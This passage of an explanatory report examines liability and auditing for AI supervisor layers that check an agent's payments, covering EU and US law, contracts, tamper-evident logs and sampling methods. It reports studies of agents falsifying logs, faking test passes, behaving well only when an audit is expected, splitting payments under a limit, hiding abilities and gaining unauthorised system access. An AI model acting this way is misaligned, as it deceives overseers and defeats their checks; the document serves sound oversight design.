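Injured people rarely have the evidence to show what went wrong inside a supervisor. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, explains that once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements. A developer that ignored a safety duty under the AI Act could therefore face a fine and find a compensation claim harder to defend, though it could still try to rebut the presumption.

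If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* notes that the maker of a final product can agree by contract not to reclaim its costs from a small company that supplied a software component. Such an agreement could help a start-up sell a supervisor to a large developer without risking bankruptcy, and it would not reduce the injured person's claim.

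### Three American rules and a Canadian case

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

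The decision suggests that the wholesaler could not refuse to compensate a vendor on the grounds that its agent or supervisor had made the mistake. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also about wrong information rather than an action such as a payment, and the tribunal did not decide whether the company that built the chatbot could be liable.

California has ruled out a similar excuse by statute. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This wording could cover the agent's developer, the wholesaler and an outside supplier whose supervisor uses AI. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of the fault belongs to others, including one another.

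*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns a supplier whose software takes part in its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let parts of the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly delegated screening and rejecting applicants to its software. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim.

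Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated. The agency theory relies on the wording of anti-discrimination laws, so it would not automatically apply to payments. But the theory suggests that a supplier takes on more risk when its software makes the decision. An outside supervisor that blocks job applicants by itself looks more like the software described in Mobley's complaint than one that flags applications for the employer to review does.

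The American rule that best fits an outside supervisor is Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US common law. It covers anyone who undertakes to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect other people. A provider whose carelessness leads to physical harm may be liable to the injured person if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that its customer owed to that person, or if someone relied on the provider.

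Suppose the security company also supervises an agent that directs forklifts in the wholesaler's warehouse, and the company's carelessness lets a forklift hit a delivery driver. The company could argue that it did not increase the risk, since the forklift would have been just as dangerous with no supervisor. The driver would have a good answer if the wholesaler had sent its human safety marshal home because it relied on the supervisor. The rule also covers free services, so a developer could not escape it just by including a supervisor at no extra charge.

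Section 324A covers only physical harm, so it would not help the wholesaler recover a stolen payment or the tile maker deal with a late one.

### How contracts move the loss

Who pays for a supervisor's mistake usually depends most on the contracts the companies sign. A liability cap limits what one company must pay the other, often to a year's fees. An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, such as the cost of claims by outsiders. Insurance passes part of the loss to an insurer in exchange for a premium.

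Suppose the outside supplier charges the wholesaler $2,000 a month and caps its liability at 12 months' fees, or $24,000. The wholesaler also has a crime insurance policy that pays up to $100,000 after the wholesaler has borne the first $10,000 of any loss that remains. If the supplier accepts that it broke the contract, the losses would fall like this:

| | One missed payment | Ten missed payments after a faulty update |
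|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $18,400 | $184,000 |
| Supplier pays | $18,400 | $24,000 |
| Insurer pays | $0 | $100,000 |
| Wholesaler bears | $0 | $60,000 |

The cap makes no difference to a single mistake but matters much more for an update that affects many payments. If 40 wholesalers used the same supervisor and each lost $184,000, their losses would total $7.36 million, but the supplier would owe at most $960,000. A small supplier might not have even that much, so its customers should ask how much insurance it carries. They should also check their own policies, because an insurer may refuse to cover a payment that the wholesaler's own system authorised.

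An indemnity can shift a loss to a company that did not cause it. The security company might require the wholesaler to cover any claim a vendor brings over a blocked payment. If the tile maker sued the security company and won, the wholesaler would have to reimburse the security company for its own software's mistake.

The tile maker never agreed to these terms, so none of them binds it. It can still demand the full $18,400 from the wholesaler, however much the wholesaler can recover from anyone else. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to people injured by a defective product. But being free of the cap helps only an outsider who has a claim. The delivery driver may well have a claim against the security company, but the tile maker probably does not, because its loss is only financial.

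### Why agency law's usual remedies may fail

Agency law has long governed cases where one party, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act on its behalf, as a company does with a manager. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) asks how well the usual ways of controlling such agents would work on software. Kolt draws ideas from agency law but does not claim that it already applies to AI.

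The usual methods are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. A company can motivate a manager with shares, but an AI agent does not necessarily care about money, and training it to care could create a conflict of interest. Kolt adds that an AI agent often causes harm because it is not good enough at the task, which a bonus would not fix. Enforcement has a similar weakness, since a fine or the threat of prison may not deter software. Shutting an agent down may also be expensive if a business depends on it.

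Monitoring matters most for a supervisor, and Kolt raises several doubts about it. Agents work too fast and at too large a scale for people to check everything. Some of their decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even with full information. People may also struggle to monitor a system that a company adopted because it outperforms them. AI monitors address the problem of speed, but they are open to the same failures as the agents they watch and may lead people to trust those agents more, so that a failure does more damage. Finally, monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent or punish them.

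This last point applies less to a supervisor layer than to monitoring in general, because a supervisor can block an action before it takes effect. Payments are also easier to judge than most of Kolt's examples, since the wholesaler can check an account number against its vendor list. The worry about misplaced trust is more serious. The forklift case, in which the wholesaler dismissed its safety marshal because it had a supervisor, shows how such trust could arise.

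Kolt doubts that incentives and enforcement work on the software itself, but a lawsuit can still influence the companies behind it. Kolt finds agency law more useful for influencing those companies. Agency law holds a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and a similar rule could apply to companies that design, deploy or supervise AI agents. Such a rule would cover a wholesaler that let a clerk's queue go unread.

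Agency law generally limits a principal's liability to foreseeable harm, which Kolt doubts is suitable for AI agents that behave unpredictably. This limit might discourage developers from publishing their tests, because a developer that published its supervisor's miss rate would find it hard to call the next miss unforeseeable. Agency law also expects more care from specialists. Kolt fears that the best-resourced AI companies would respond by avoiding specialised agents and leaving them to weaker firms. Similarly, a large developer might offer a general-purpose supervisor and leave the checking of payments to a start-up.

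### Should liability follow control?

Many people's first instinct is that whoever controls the supervisor should pay for its mistakes. A lawsuit can push a company to improve the software only if that company can change it. The faulty update is the best example, because the company that released it could have tested it on last month's payments first and the tile maker could not.

The principle works less well when companies can choose how much control to have. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that under ordinary agency law operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate." If only the company in control had to pay, the wholesaler could protect itself by handing every decision to the security company and never looking at the results.

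EU product law may create a milder form of this incentive for developers. A developer is liable for defects in a supervisor it includes with its agent, but may not be liable for defects in one it lets customers connect themselves. Doing less for safety could therefore reduce a developer's liability, though not eliminate it, because an agent sold without reasonable safeguards might itself be defective.

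A person can also have formal control but very little control in practice. A clerk who receives 50 escalations a day can refuse any of them, but the manager who decided how many clerks to hire, or the developer whose software escalates too much, has more influence over whether the clerk notices a fraudulent one.

Kolt proposes a different test, based on how well each company could have prevented the harm and whether it has the resources to put it right. The ability to prevent harm includes access to information, such as safety tests, and the power to change how the agent works. This test handles the overloaded clerk better because it assigns responsibility to the manager or the developer. It also doesn't reward the wholesaler for looking away, because the wholesaler could have prevented the harm by looking.

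The second half of the test, which considers who can afford to pay, is harder to accept. The AI laboratory is probably the richest company in the wholesaler's case, but it has never seen the vendor list. If the laboratory had to cover stolen payments because it could afford to, the wholesaler would have less reason to call a vendor about a changed account. If a supplier can't afford to cover a loss, it is better to require it to carry insurance than to make someone else responsible.

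For payments, the existing pattern is better than it first looks. The wholesaler still owes the vendor even if it gives up control of the supervisor. It can then seek compensation from whichever company controlled the part of the supervisor that failed, provided it can prove which one that was.

The liability cap is the weak point. In the example, the outside supplier fully controlled the faulty update but paid 13% of the loss. A wholesaler that wants the supplier to test updates carefully should try to negotiate a separate, higher cap for losses from faulty updates, even if the monthly fee goes up.

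## Whether the intervention log can be trusted

To recover a stolen payment from the company whose part of the supervisor failed, the wholesaler has to prove what the supervisor did. The main evidence is the intervention log, and the company that keeps it may be the one the wholesaler wants to sue. An outsider can use cryptography to check, with fairly little computation, whether anyone has altered the log's entries. Cryptography can't detect entries the supervisor failed to write, so the outsider needs a second record, written by someone else, to find those omissions.

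### What each entry should contain

The table shows a useful entry for the roof-tile payment and the reason an auditor would need each field.

| Field | Entry for the tile payment | What an auditor needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action and its arguments | Pay $18,400 to the tile maker, with the account and invoice numbers | Checking the amount and the account against the rules |
| Rule version | Payment rules, version 12 | Knowing whether the limit that day was $10,000 or $25,000 |
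| Supervisor version | Release 4.3 | Finding every payment that a faulty update handled |
| Decision | Escalated | Separating the software's decisions from the clerk's |
| Reason | Above the limit, and the account changed last week | Seeing whether the right rule applied |
| Human override | The clerk's name, the time, and the details she approved | Checking that a person approved this account and amount |
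| Outcome | The bank accepted the payment, with its reference number | Confirming that the money moved, and only once |

Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. If the wholesaler's log recorded payees but not account numbers, an auditor could not check any of the 50,000 payments against the rule on changed accounts.

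*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list, adding the documents the agent read, the agent's code version and, if the work came from another agent, which agent assigned it. It also recommends that each approval carry a signature tied to the exact action, because otherwise anyone who can write to the log could add a clerk's name to it.

They leave out the model's reasoning, which varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and may be off limits for customers to log under the model provider's contract. But Bengio and colleagues ask agent developers to record it. An auditor needs the reasoning less when checking payments than when checking a coding agent's commands.

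The log also needs an entry for each of the 49,000 payments that the supervisor allowed, because an auditor has to search these for missed violations, including split payments. The auditor also needs these entries to find payments that bypassed the supervisor by comparing the log with the bank statement. Without them, both allowed payments and those that bypassed the supervisor would appear on the statement but not in the log.

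They take up too little storage to justify leaving them out. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds 512 bytes per entry, or about 26 megabytes for the wholesaler's whole month.

### How to expose an altered entry

The usual method has four steps:

1. Hash the entry. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit produces a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find another text that produces the same one.
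2. Chain the entries. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, and its own fingerprint covers everything in it, including that earlier one.
3. Sign the entries. The log's keeper adds a digital signature made with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed.
4. Lodge a checkpoint. At set times, the keeper sends the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to an outsider, who stores them with the date.

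Suppose the log holds three payments (real fingerprints are much longer than these):

| Entry | Payment | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,200 to a timber yard, allowed | None | 4f1 |
| 2 | $18,400 to a recently changed account, allowed | 4f1 | b83 |
| 3 | $950 to a courier, allowed | b83 | 27e |

Entry 2 is a missed violation, because the supervisor should have held the payment for a clerk. If someone deletes it, the courier's entry still contains b83, but the entry now before it has the fingerprint 4f1, so the chain is broken. Changing $18,400 to $8,400 would also break the chain, because the altered text would no longer produce b83. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for logs of this kind, recalculates every fingerprint and reports the entry where the mismatch occurs.

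A party that controls the whole log can do better than delete one entry. It can also rebuild everything that follows:

| Entry | Payment | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,200 to a timber yard, allowed | None | 4f1 |
| 2 | $950 to a courier, allowed | 4f1 | 9d5 |

This log passes the same check because it is a valid chain of two payments. *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains that a hash chain contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every link. The last entry is the easiest to change because no later entry holds its fingerprint. Signatures would stop an intruder who lacks the secret key, but the company that owns the key could still sign the new version.

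The checkpoint makes the rebuilt log detectable. If the wholesaler's accountant received "three entries, ending in 27e" that evening, a log of two entries ending in 9d5 cannot be the same log. The accountant learns nothing about the payments from the fingerprint. The checkpoint also makes it harder for the keeper to show one version of the log to the bank and another to an insurer, since both can compare their version with the accountant's checkpoint.

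Some descriptions of hash chains leave this step out. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum that promotes an open-source logging tool, recommends hash chains as a simple way to make tampering evident "without a trusted third party". That is true only if the person tampering cannot rewrite the rest of the chain. Similarly, Nian and colleagues grade logs on a scale from unprotected through append-only and hash-chained to signed, so a log could earn the top grade even if its owner could still rebuild it.

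A checkpoint protects only the log entries made before it. The wholesaler's agent proposes about 2,500 payments per working day, so with a daily checkpoint the keeper could rewrite up to 2,500 entries before anyone outside had a fingerprint of them. An hourly checkpoint would cut that to about 300. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that if an attacker takes over the computer that writes the log, no chain can guarantee that later entries are true.

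They record their own checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single company controls. This costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries, so the wholesaler would pay just over a dollar a month. But they recommend it mainly for parties that have not agreed on a neutral outsider in advance. The wholesaler and its supplier can name an accounting firm in their contract, which is simpler.

### Intact but incomplete

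These steps protect the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed an entry since the supervisor wrote it. They don't ensure completeness, meaning that every action has an entry. If the supervisor never logs the $18,400 payment, the chain is still unbroken, and the accountant receives a correct checkpoint of an incomplete log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder.

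CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on AI logs, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", but a supplier that advertises a log with guaranteed integrity may be promising much less.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain catches a log that was false when written. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider log falsely as it worked. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never written. The hash chain passed all 28 logs because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

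The researchers also kept an outside log that the program could not write to. It recorded everything that passed between the program and the model, every process the program started, and every file it changed. They then compared the two logs, counting anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the program's log as an invention. This comparison caught all 28 false logs.

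That was an easy test, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. For a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs and then made one change to each of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the changes and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. It did worse on an earlier set of records, where the rules set beforehand wrongly flagged 37 of 115 untouched records. That number fell to one only after the researchers added exemptions, some of which they wrote after reading those records. An auditor comparing payment logs should probably expect a similar period of adjustment.

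Gaps can also arise without dishonesty. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool request at a time. If the model sends several, the program rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues had not altered the program, but in 19 of 28 runs with one model they found that replies were missing, for this or one other reason, from logs that looked orderly and complete.

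Careful reading does not reliably reveal which records have been altered. The best of three AI readers noticed 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of untouched ones. Another noticed 85% but also wrongly suspected 42% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used an AI model to read the source code. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit.

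All the experiments involved coding tasks of seven minutes or less, and they tested logs written by agent programs, not by supervisors. When another company runs the supervisor, the supervisor's log is an outside record of what the agent did. But it is not an outside record of what the supervisor did, so an auditor checking the supervisor with only that log is still relying on a record written by the system being audited.

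### Why the audited party's own log is not enough

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that an auditor cannot solve this problem from the log alone. Suppose an outside supplier runs the supervisor and claims that, throughout March, it held every payment above $10,000 to a recently changed account until a clerk approved it. The auditor receives only the supplier's log, which contains three such payments, all of them held. At least two histories fit that log:

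- The agent proposed three such payments, so the claim is true.
- The agent proposed four, the supervisor let one through, and the supplier left that one out of the log, so the claim is false.

The auditor reads the same log whether the supplier omitted a payment or was honest, so either accepting or rejecting the claim could be wrong. The only verdict that is never wrong is that the log cannot settle the question. Signatures, chains and checkpoints don't change this, because they cover only the entries the supplier chose to write.

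The proof assumes that the audited party could omit a violation without changing any record that someone else keeps. Even then, the supplier's log can disprove a claim of full compliance. One covered payment in the log with no match in a complete record of approvals is enough, even if many other log entries are missing. Confirming full compliance is much harder because it requires evidence about every payment.

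Zhao and colleagues also argue that the parties should settle what a claim means before anyone reads the records. The parties should name the version of the rule, the actions and period covered, the records needed, who writes each one, and how the auditor will decide. The claim "Our supervisor is safe" is inadequate because it specifies none of these. The method is sensible, but Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with invented records and have not tested it on a working agent.

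### Checking the log against other records

The wholesaler's bank already keeps a record that the supplier cannot alter. Suppose the supervisor allowed 49,000 payments, clerks released 150 of the 200 escalated ones, and nobody released a blocked one. The bank should show 49,150 payments by the agent. If it shows 49,153, three payments have no matching entry in the log. They may have bypassed the supervisor, or the supervisor may have failed to log them. A member of staff may also have made them from the same account, which is a good reason to give the agent its own account.

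Matching totals would not be enough, since a missing entry and an invented one can cancel out. The auditor has to match each payment by reference number, payee, account and amount, and use each line of the bank statement only once. Dai and colleagues found they needed that last rule when they asked an AI model to get invented entries past their comparison. Copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked in all 35 attempts, but stopped working once each genuine sentence could count only once.

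The bank statement has a large gap of its own. A blocked payment never reaches the bank, so if the supplier left 100 wrongful blocks out of its log, the statement would look no different. Other records can help:

| Record | Who writes it | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | The bank | Payments that are missing from the log or differ from it | Blocked payments |
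| Stored copies of the agent's requests | The model developer | Payments the agent proposed, including blocked ones | Whether money moved |
| Record of approvals | The wholesaler's sign-in system | Whether a clerk approved this account and amount | Whether she understood what she approved |
| Statement of unpaid invoices | The vendor | Late payments, which may point to wrongful blocks | Why a payment was late |

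Model developers' stored copies of exchanges are a promising way for an auditor to check an operator that runs both the supervisor and the outside log. Dai and colleagues retrieved one company's copies of 708 exchanges with its model, and every one matched their outside log exactly. This check works only if the model developer stores the exchanges and agrees to release them.

The wholesaler's sign-in system, like its gateway, provides an independent record only when someone other than the wholesaler is under audit.

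An independent record can also contain false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had an agent program change a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the record of messages to the model contained the false result. Only the record of what the computer had done revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. For the wholesaler, this favours records of effects, such as the bank statement, over copies of messages between the agent and the supervisor.

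### Who should keep the log

Any keeper that holds the signing key can alter the log if no outsider has a checkpoint. Developers, operators and third parties differ more in why they might alter the log, and in how else it could become unavailable, than in their ability to alter it.

| Keeper | Reason to alter or withhold entries | How the log might be lost | Who gains access to personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
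| Developer | Missed violations could lead to claims and lost customers | The contract ends, or old entries expire | The developer's staff, for many customers at once |
| Operator | Its own overrides and loosened rules could weaken an insurance claim | Poor backups, or a failed move to new software | Nobody outside the business |
| Outside supplier that runs the supervisor | Much the same as the developer's | The supplier closes or loses the contract | The supplier's staff |
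| Separate records company | Little, apart from a dispute over fees | The company closes or suffers an attack | Its staff, unless the entries are encrypted |

The wholesaler's log contains some personal data, because some vendors are sole traders whose names and bank details appear in it. This is a modest concern, but it would be a serious one for an agent that ranks job applicants, because every entry would describe a person.

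The wholesaler's best arrangement is probably to split the work. The supplier would sign each entry as it makes the decision and immediately send the wholesaler a copy. The wholesaler would give its accountant a daily checkpoint, which would show the accountant no personal data. The wholesaler could not invent entries because it lacks the supplier's key, and its signed copies would let it detect any that the supplier later changed. It would still need to compare the log with the bank statement, because this arrangement would not reveal a payment that the supplier never logged.

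Encryption can limit what an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the contents of each entry separately from the chain and encrypt each one with its own key. An auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot open the rest. The protection depends on cooperation, because a court or regulator that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every entry in it. Storing the contents separately also lets the keeper delete personal data that is no longer needed without breaking the chain of fingerprints.

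Cryptography cannot make a keeper hand over a log or restore one it has lost. The accountant's fingerprint would show that 50,000 entries once existed, but would not reveal their contents. The contract therefore has to cover access, including how quickly the supplier must provide the log and for how long after the contract ends. It could also specify who bears the loss when entries are missing. The wholesaler might reasonably ask that both companies treat a disputed payment as one the supervisor should have stopped if the supplier cannot produce the log entry for it. EU product liability law takes a similar approach to manufacturers that ignore a court order to disclose evidence.

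### What the law and draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the developer's monitoring after the sale, and let the operator monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the developer to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the operator. Each must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

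These duties will probably cover the wholesaler's hiring agent from December 2027 but not its payments agent. The developer and the operator must keep logs only to the extent that they control them, so if an outside supplier keeps the supervisor's log, each could argue that the duty does not apply to it. Six months may also be too short for a rejected applicant who learns only later that software ranked her, and brokers must keep records for much longer. None of the three articles requires a hash chain, an outside checkpoint or an independent record.

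Standards bodies are filling in some of the detail, but the main documents were all still drafts in September 2026:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, at ISO's stage 50.20 since 28 August | Logging of events in AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | Sent to CEN's members for comment on 28 May, and listed as "under approval" on 29 September | Logging under the AI Act |
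| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | First draft from an IETF working group | How agents identify themselves, obtain permissions and leave audit records |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as a set of common capabilities and requirements, with a model of the information to record. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European standard builds on this technical work and connects it to the AI Act. If the EU formally adopts the European standard, developers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would leave developers of hiring systems about six months to prepare.

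The European draft is stricter than the Act in at least one respect. Where harm would be irreversible, it requires the log to be kept until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. But traceability, as the draft defines it, is meant only to let an authority or the developer verify that the system ran as sold and within its intended purpose. An auditor hired by the wholesaler would check whether each decision followed the wholesaler's own rules, and a log could meet the definition without containing enough information for that check.

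AIMS comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, it began as a personal draft by a few specialists who thought that agents needed a better combination of existing standards, not new ones. It creates no legal duties. Zhao and colleagues report that AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but that the minimum fields cover only the action an agent requested, not details such as the recipient. An entry with only those fields could show that the wholesaler's agent asked to make a payment, but not to whom or for how much.

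Another draft submitted to the IETF goes further. It argues that operators can alter the logs they control, and calls for records that someone else holds, that reveal omissions, and that an outsider can verify without the operator's cooperation. The draft is one contributor's proposal, which the IETF has not endorsed.

Zhao and colleagues want official guidance to require a named second writer for every type of consequential action, along with routine comparison of the two records. This would be easy for payments, because the bank already keeps a statement, but much harder for the wholesaler's hiring agent. When the agent rejects an applicant, no money moves and no outside company needs to record the decision. The closest thing to a bank statement may be the applicants' own copies of their applications, which nobody collects.

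## How an auditor tests the supervisor's decisions

Suppose the wholesaler's log is complete and matches the bank statement. The log shows that the supervisor allowed 49,000 payments, blocked 800 and escalated 200, but not how many of those decisions were right. An auditor can estimate that by checking random samples of payments against purchase orders and delivery records and, if necessary, confirming them with the vendor. Random sampling works well for wrongful blocks because there are only 800 blocks, but less well for missed violations, which may be a few dozen of the 49,000 allowed payments. The auditor therefore also needs ways to look for missed violations directly.

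### Estimating both errors

A random sample of 300 from the whole month would contain about 294 allowed payments, five blocked ones and one escalated one. Five blocks are too few to estimate anything reliably, so the auditor should sample each group separately.

Suppose the auditor checks 300 allowed payments and none breaks the rules. Some of the other 48,700 still might. If a share *p* of the allowed payments broke the rules, the chance that *n* random checks would all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

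(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 300 clean checks, *p* is about 1%, so the supervisor could have missed up to about 490 violations. If one of the 300 checks found a violation, that bound would rise to about 770. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or 49 violations, the auditor needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995 clean checks. At ten minutes per payment, 300 checks take 50 hours and 2,995 take about 500.

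The auditor also checks 200 of the 800 blocked payments and finds that 40 were proper. At that rate, about 160 of the 800 blocks were wrongful and 640 were right. Dividing the right blocks by the right blocks plus the missed violations gives the share of violations that the supervisor caught:

| | 300 clean checks | 2,995 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations correctly blocked | 640 | 640 |
| Violations missed, at most | 490 | 49 |
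| Share of violations caught, at least | 57% | 93% |

The supervisor could be equally good in both columns, since only the number of payments the auditor checked differs. A buyer who sees "at least 57%" should ask for that number before concluding that the supervisor is poor.

The true share of wrongful blocks could plausibly be between 15% and 26%, and at 26% the 57% would fall to about 55%. The table leaves out the 200 escalations, which are few enough for the auditor to check them all. If the clerks refused 50 of them and all 50 broke the rules, the 57% would rise to 58%. Where a clerk released a payment that broke the rules, the auditor should record the error separately, because the software was right to escalate the payment.

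An auditor also needs to be careful with the wrongful block rate, because it can be measured against all blocks or against all proper payments. The supervisor wrongly blocked 160 payments, which is about 20% of its blocks but only 0.3% of the roughly 49,000 proper payments. Both figures are correct, so a supplier could advertise the 0.3% while the clerks complain about the 20%.

An auditor can check risky payments more heavily if the estimate corrects for it. Suppose 1,000 of the allowed payments went to recently changed accounts. The auditor checks 500 of these and finds five violations, then checks 480 of the other 48,000 and finds one. Each violation in the first group represents two payments and the one in the second group represents 100, so the estimate is 110 missed violations. A single payment accounts for 100 of those 110, so the auditor should check more of the ordinary payments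 before relying on the estimate.

This correction also assumes that nobody can tell in advance which actions the auditor will check. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) simulated an agent that could. The agent attempted a violation in 79% of 500 episodes, but the estimated rate was zero because it behaved well whenever an audit was coming. The researchers also ran 4,000 live episodes with a language model that had read an instruction to hold back if it saw an audit notice. The audit put the violation rate at no more than 19.0%, but the true rate was 20.5%, although the researchers chose that analysis after the run. Hiding the notice fixed the problem, but auditing more often would not have.

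The wholesaler can avoid the difficulty by having its auditor draw the sample after the month ends, when neither the agent nor the supervisor's owner can change what happened. The auditor should draw it personally, because a supplier could leave out embarrassing payments.

### Three ways to find rare misses

Some failures are too rare for a random sample of any practical size to catch reliably. A random sample of 2,995 would have a 53% chance of missing all ten fraudulent payments in the earlier example of a faulty update. Failures can be even rarer. Holistic AI (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which models gained unauthorised access to real production systems. At that rate, the wholesaler would have about one such event a month.

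In a planted test, the auditor sends invented violations through the supervisor, such as invoices that change a vendor's bank details. The new account belongs to the wholesaler, so a miss loses no money. If the supervisor stops 94 of 100, its estimated miss rate for that kind of fraud is 6%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 12%. The auditor knows the right answer to every case in advance, which is rarely true of real payments.

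To test the supervisor alone, the auditor has to send it payment requests directly, since the agent might refuse a fake invoice by itself.

The main weakness is that auditors can plant only the frauds they have thought of. As with the tests of Claude Code's auto mode, the choice of cases can greatly change the miss rate. The tests also have to look real. If every planted invoice arrives on the first Monday of the month, the supplier's staff could learn to handle those invoices with special care, and an AI judge might treat them differently too. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a theoretical paper, argues that a misaligned AI that is unsure whether a task is a test may sometimes reveal itself, and may also behave better on real tasks because any of them could be a test. Both benefits are lost if the AI can tell tests from real tasks.

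In a replay, the auditor runs old payments through the current version of the supervisor, which is a natural way to check an update. The supplier could replay last month's 50,000 payments before releasing a new version, and people would need to examine only the payments on which the old and new versions disagreed. If the new version had stopped checking for changed accounts, it would allow payments that the old one had escalated, and the fault would be obvious within hours.

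But replay won't reveal a violation that both versions miss, because they won't disagree about it. The auditor also has to restore the records as they were on the day of the original decision. Otherwise, if a fraudster's account has since been added to the vendor list, the supervisor will now approve a payment that it should have held.

Replay works best when each decision stands alone, as most payments do. When an agent works through many steps, blocking the second step would have changed everything it did afterwards, so the replay is really a different episode, as Zhu and colleagues point out. A replay also uses requests from the old agent, so an auditor cannot learn from last month's payments how the supervisor will handle requests that only a new model would make. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers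 at Oxford and SaferAI, a safety organisation, who warn that a new model behaves differently from the old one from its first day, while its monitor keeps judging it by the old model's habits.

Banks use software to flag transactions that might be money laundering, and each rule raises an alert above a set threshold, or line. *AML Model Validation Requirements*, from the compliance vendor Sphinx, explains how to use below-the-line testing to check whether the threshold is too high. The tester lowers the threshold, replays past transactions and reviews a sample of the extra alerts. Above-the-line testing does the reverse, checking whether the current threshold produces too many pointless alerts. The consultancy Continental Risk Advisors recommends drawing a separate random sample from each type of transaction, recording an outcome for every case, and using confidence intervals to justify any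 change.

Suppose the auditor tests the wholesaler's $10,000 limit on payments to recently changed accounts by lowering it to $5,000, and finds 400 allowed payments between the two amounts. The auditor checks 100 of them and finds three frauds, including one of the $9,200 payments that the agent created by splitting a larger one. The 400 payments therefore include about 12 frauds, though anything from 4 to 34 is plausible. Permanently lowering the limit would stop these frauds, but it would also raise the clerks' escalations from 200 to 600 a month.

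This method tests only decisions near the threshold. It would miss a fraudulent payment of $2,000, or a payment of any size to a dishonest vendor whose account has not changed. It also requires a threshold that the auditor can move, such as a fixed limit or the cutoff on an AI judge's risk scores, so it doesn't work on a judge that answers only "allow" or "block".

The auditor should keep the results of these methods separate from the random sample. The methods are for finding faults to repair, and only a random sample can support an estimate for the whole month. For example, finding three frauds in 100 payments just under the limit does not imply that 3% of all 49,000 allowed payments are fraudulent.

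### Screening every payment with AI

An auditor could instead have an AI model read all 49,000 allowed payments and pass the suspicious ones to a person. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models on records of AI agents at work that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. With 5% of innocent records wrongly flagged, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Two other models refused to do the work.

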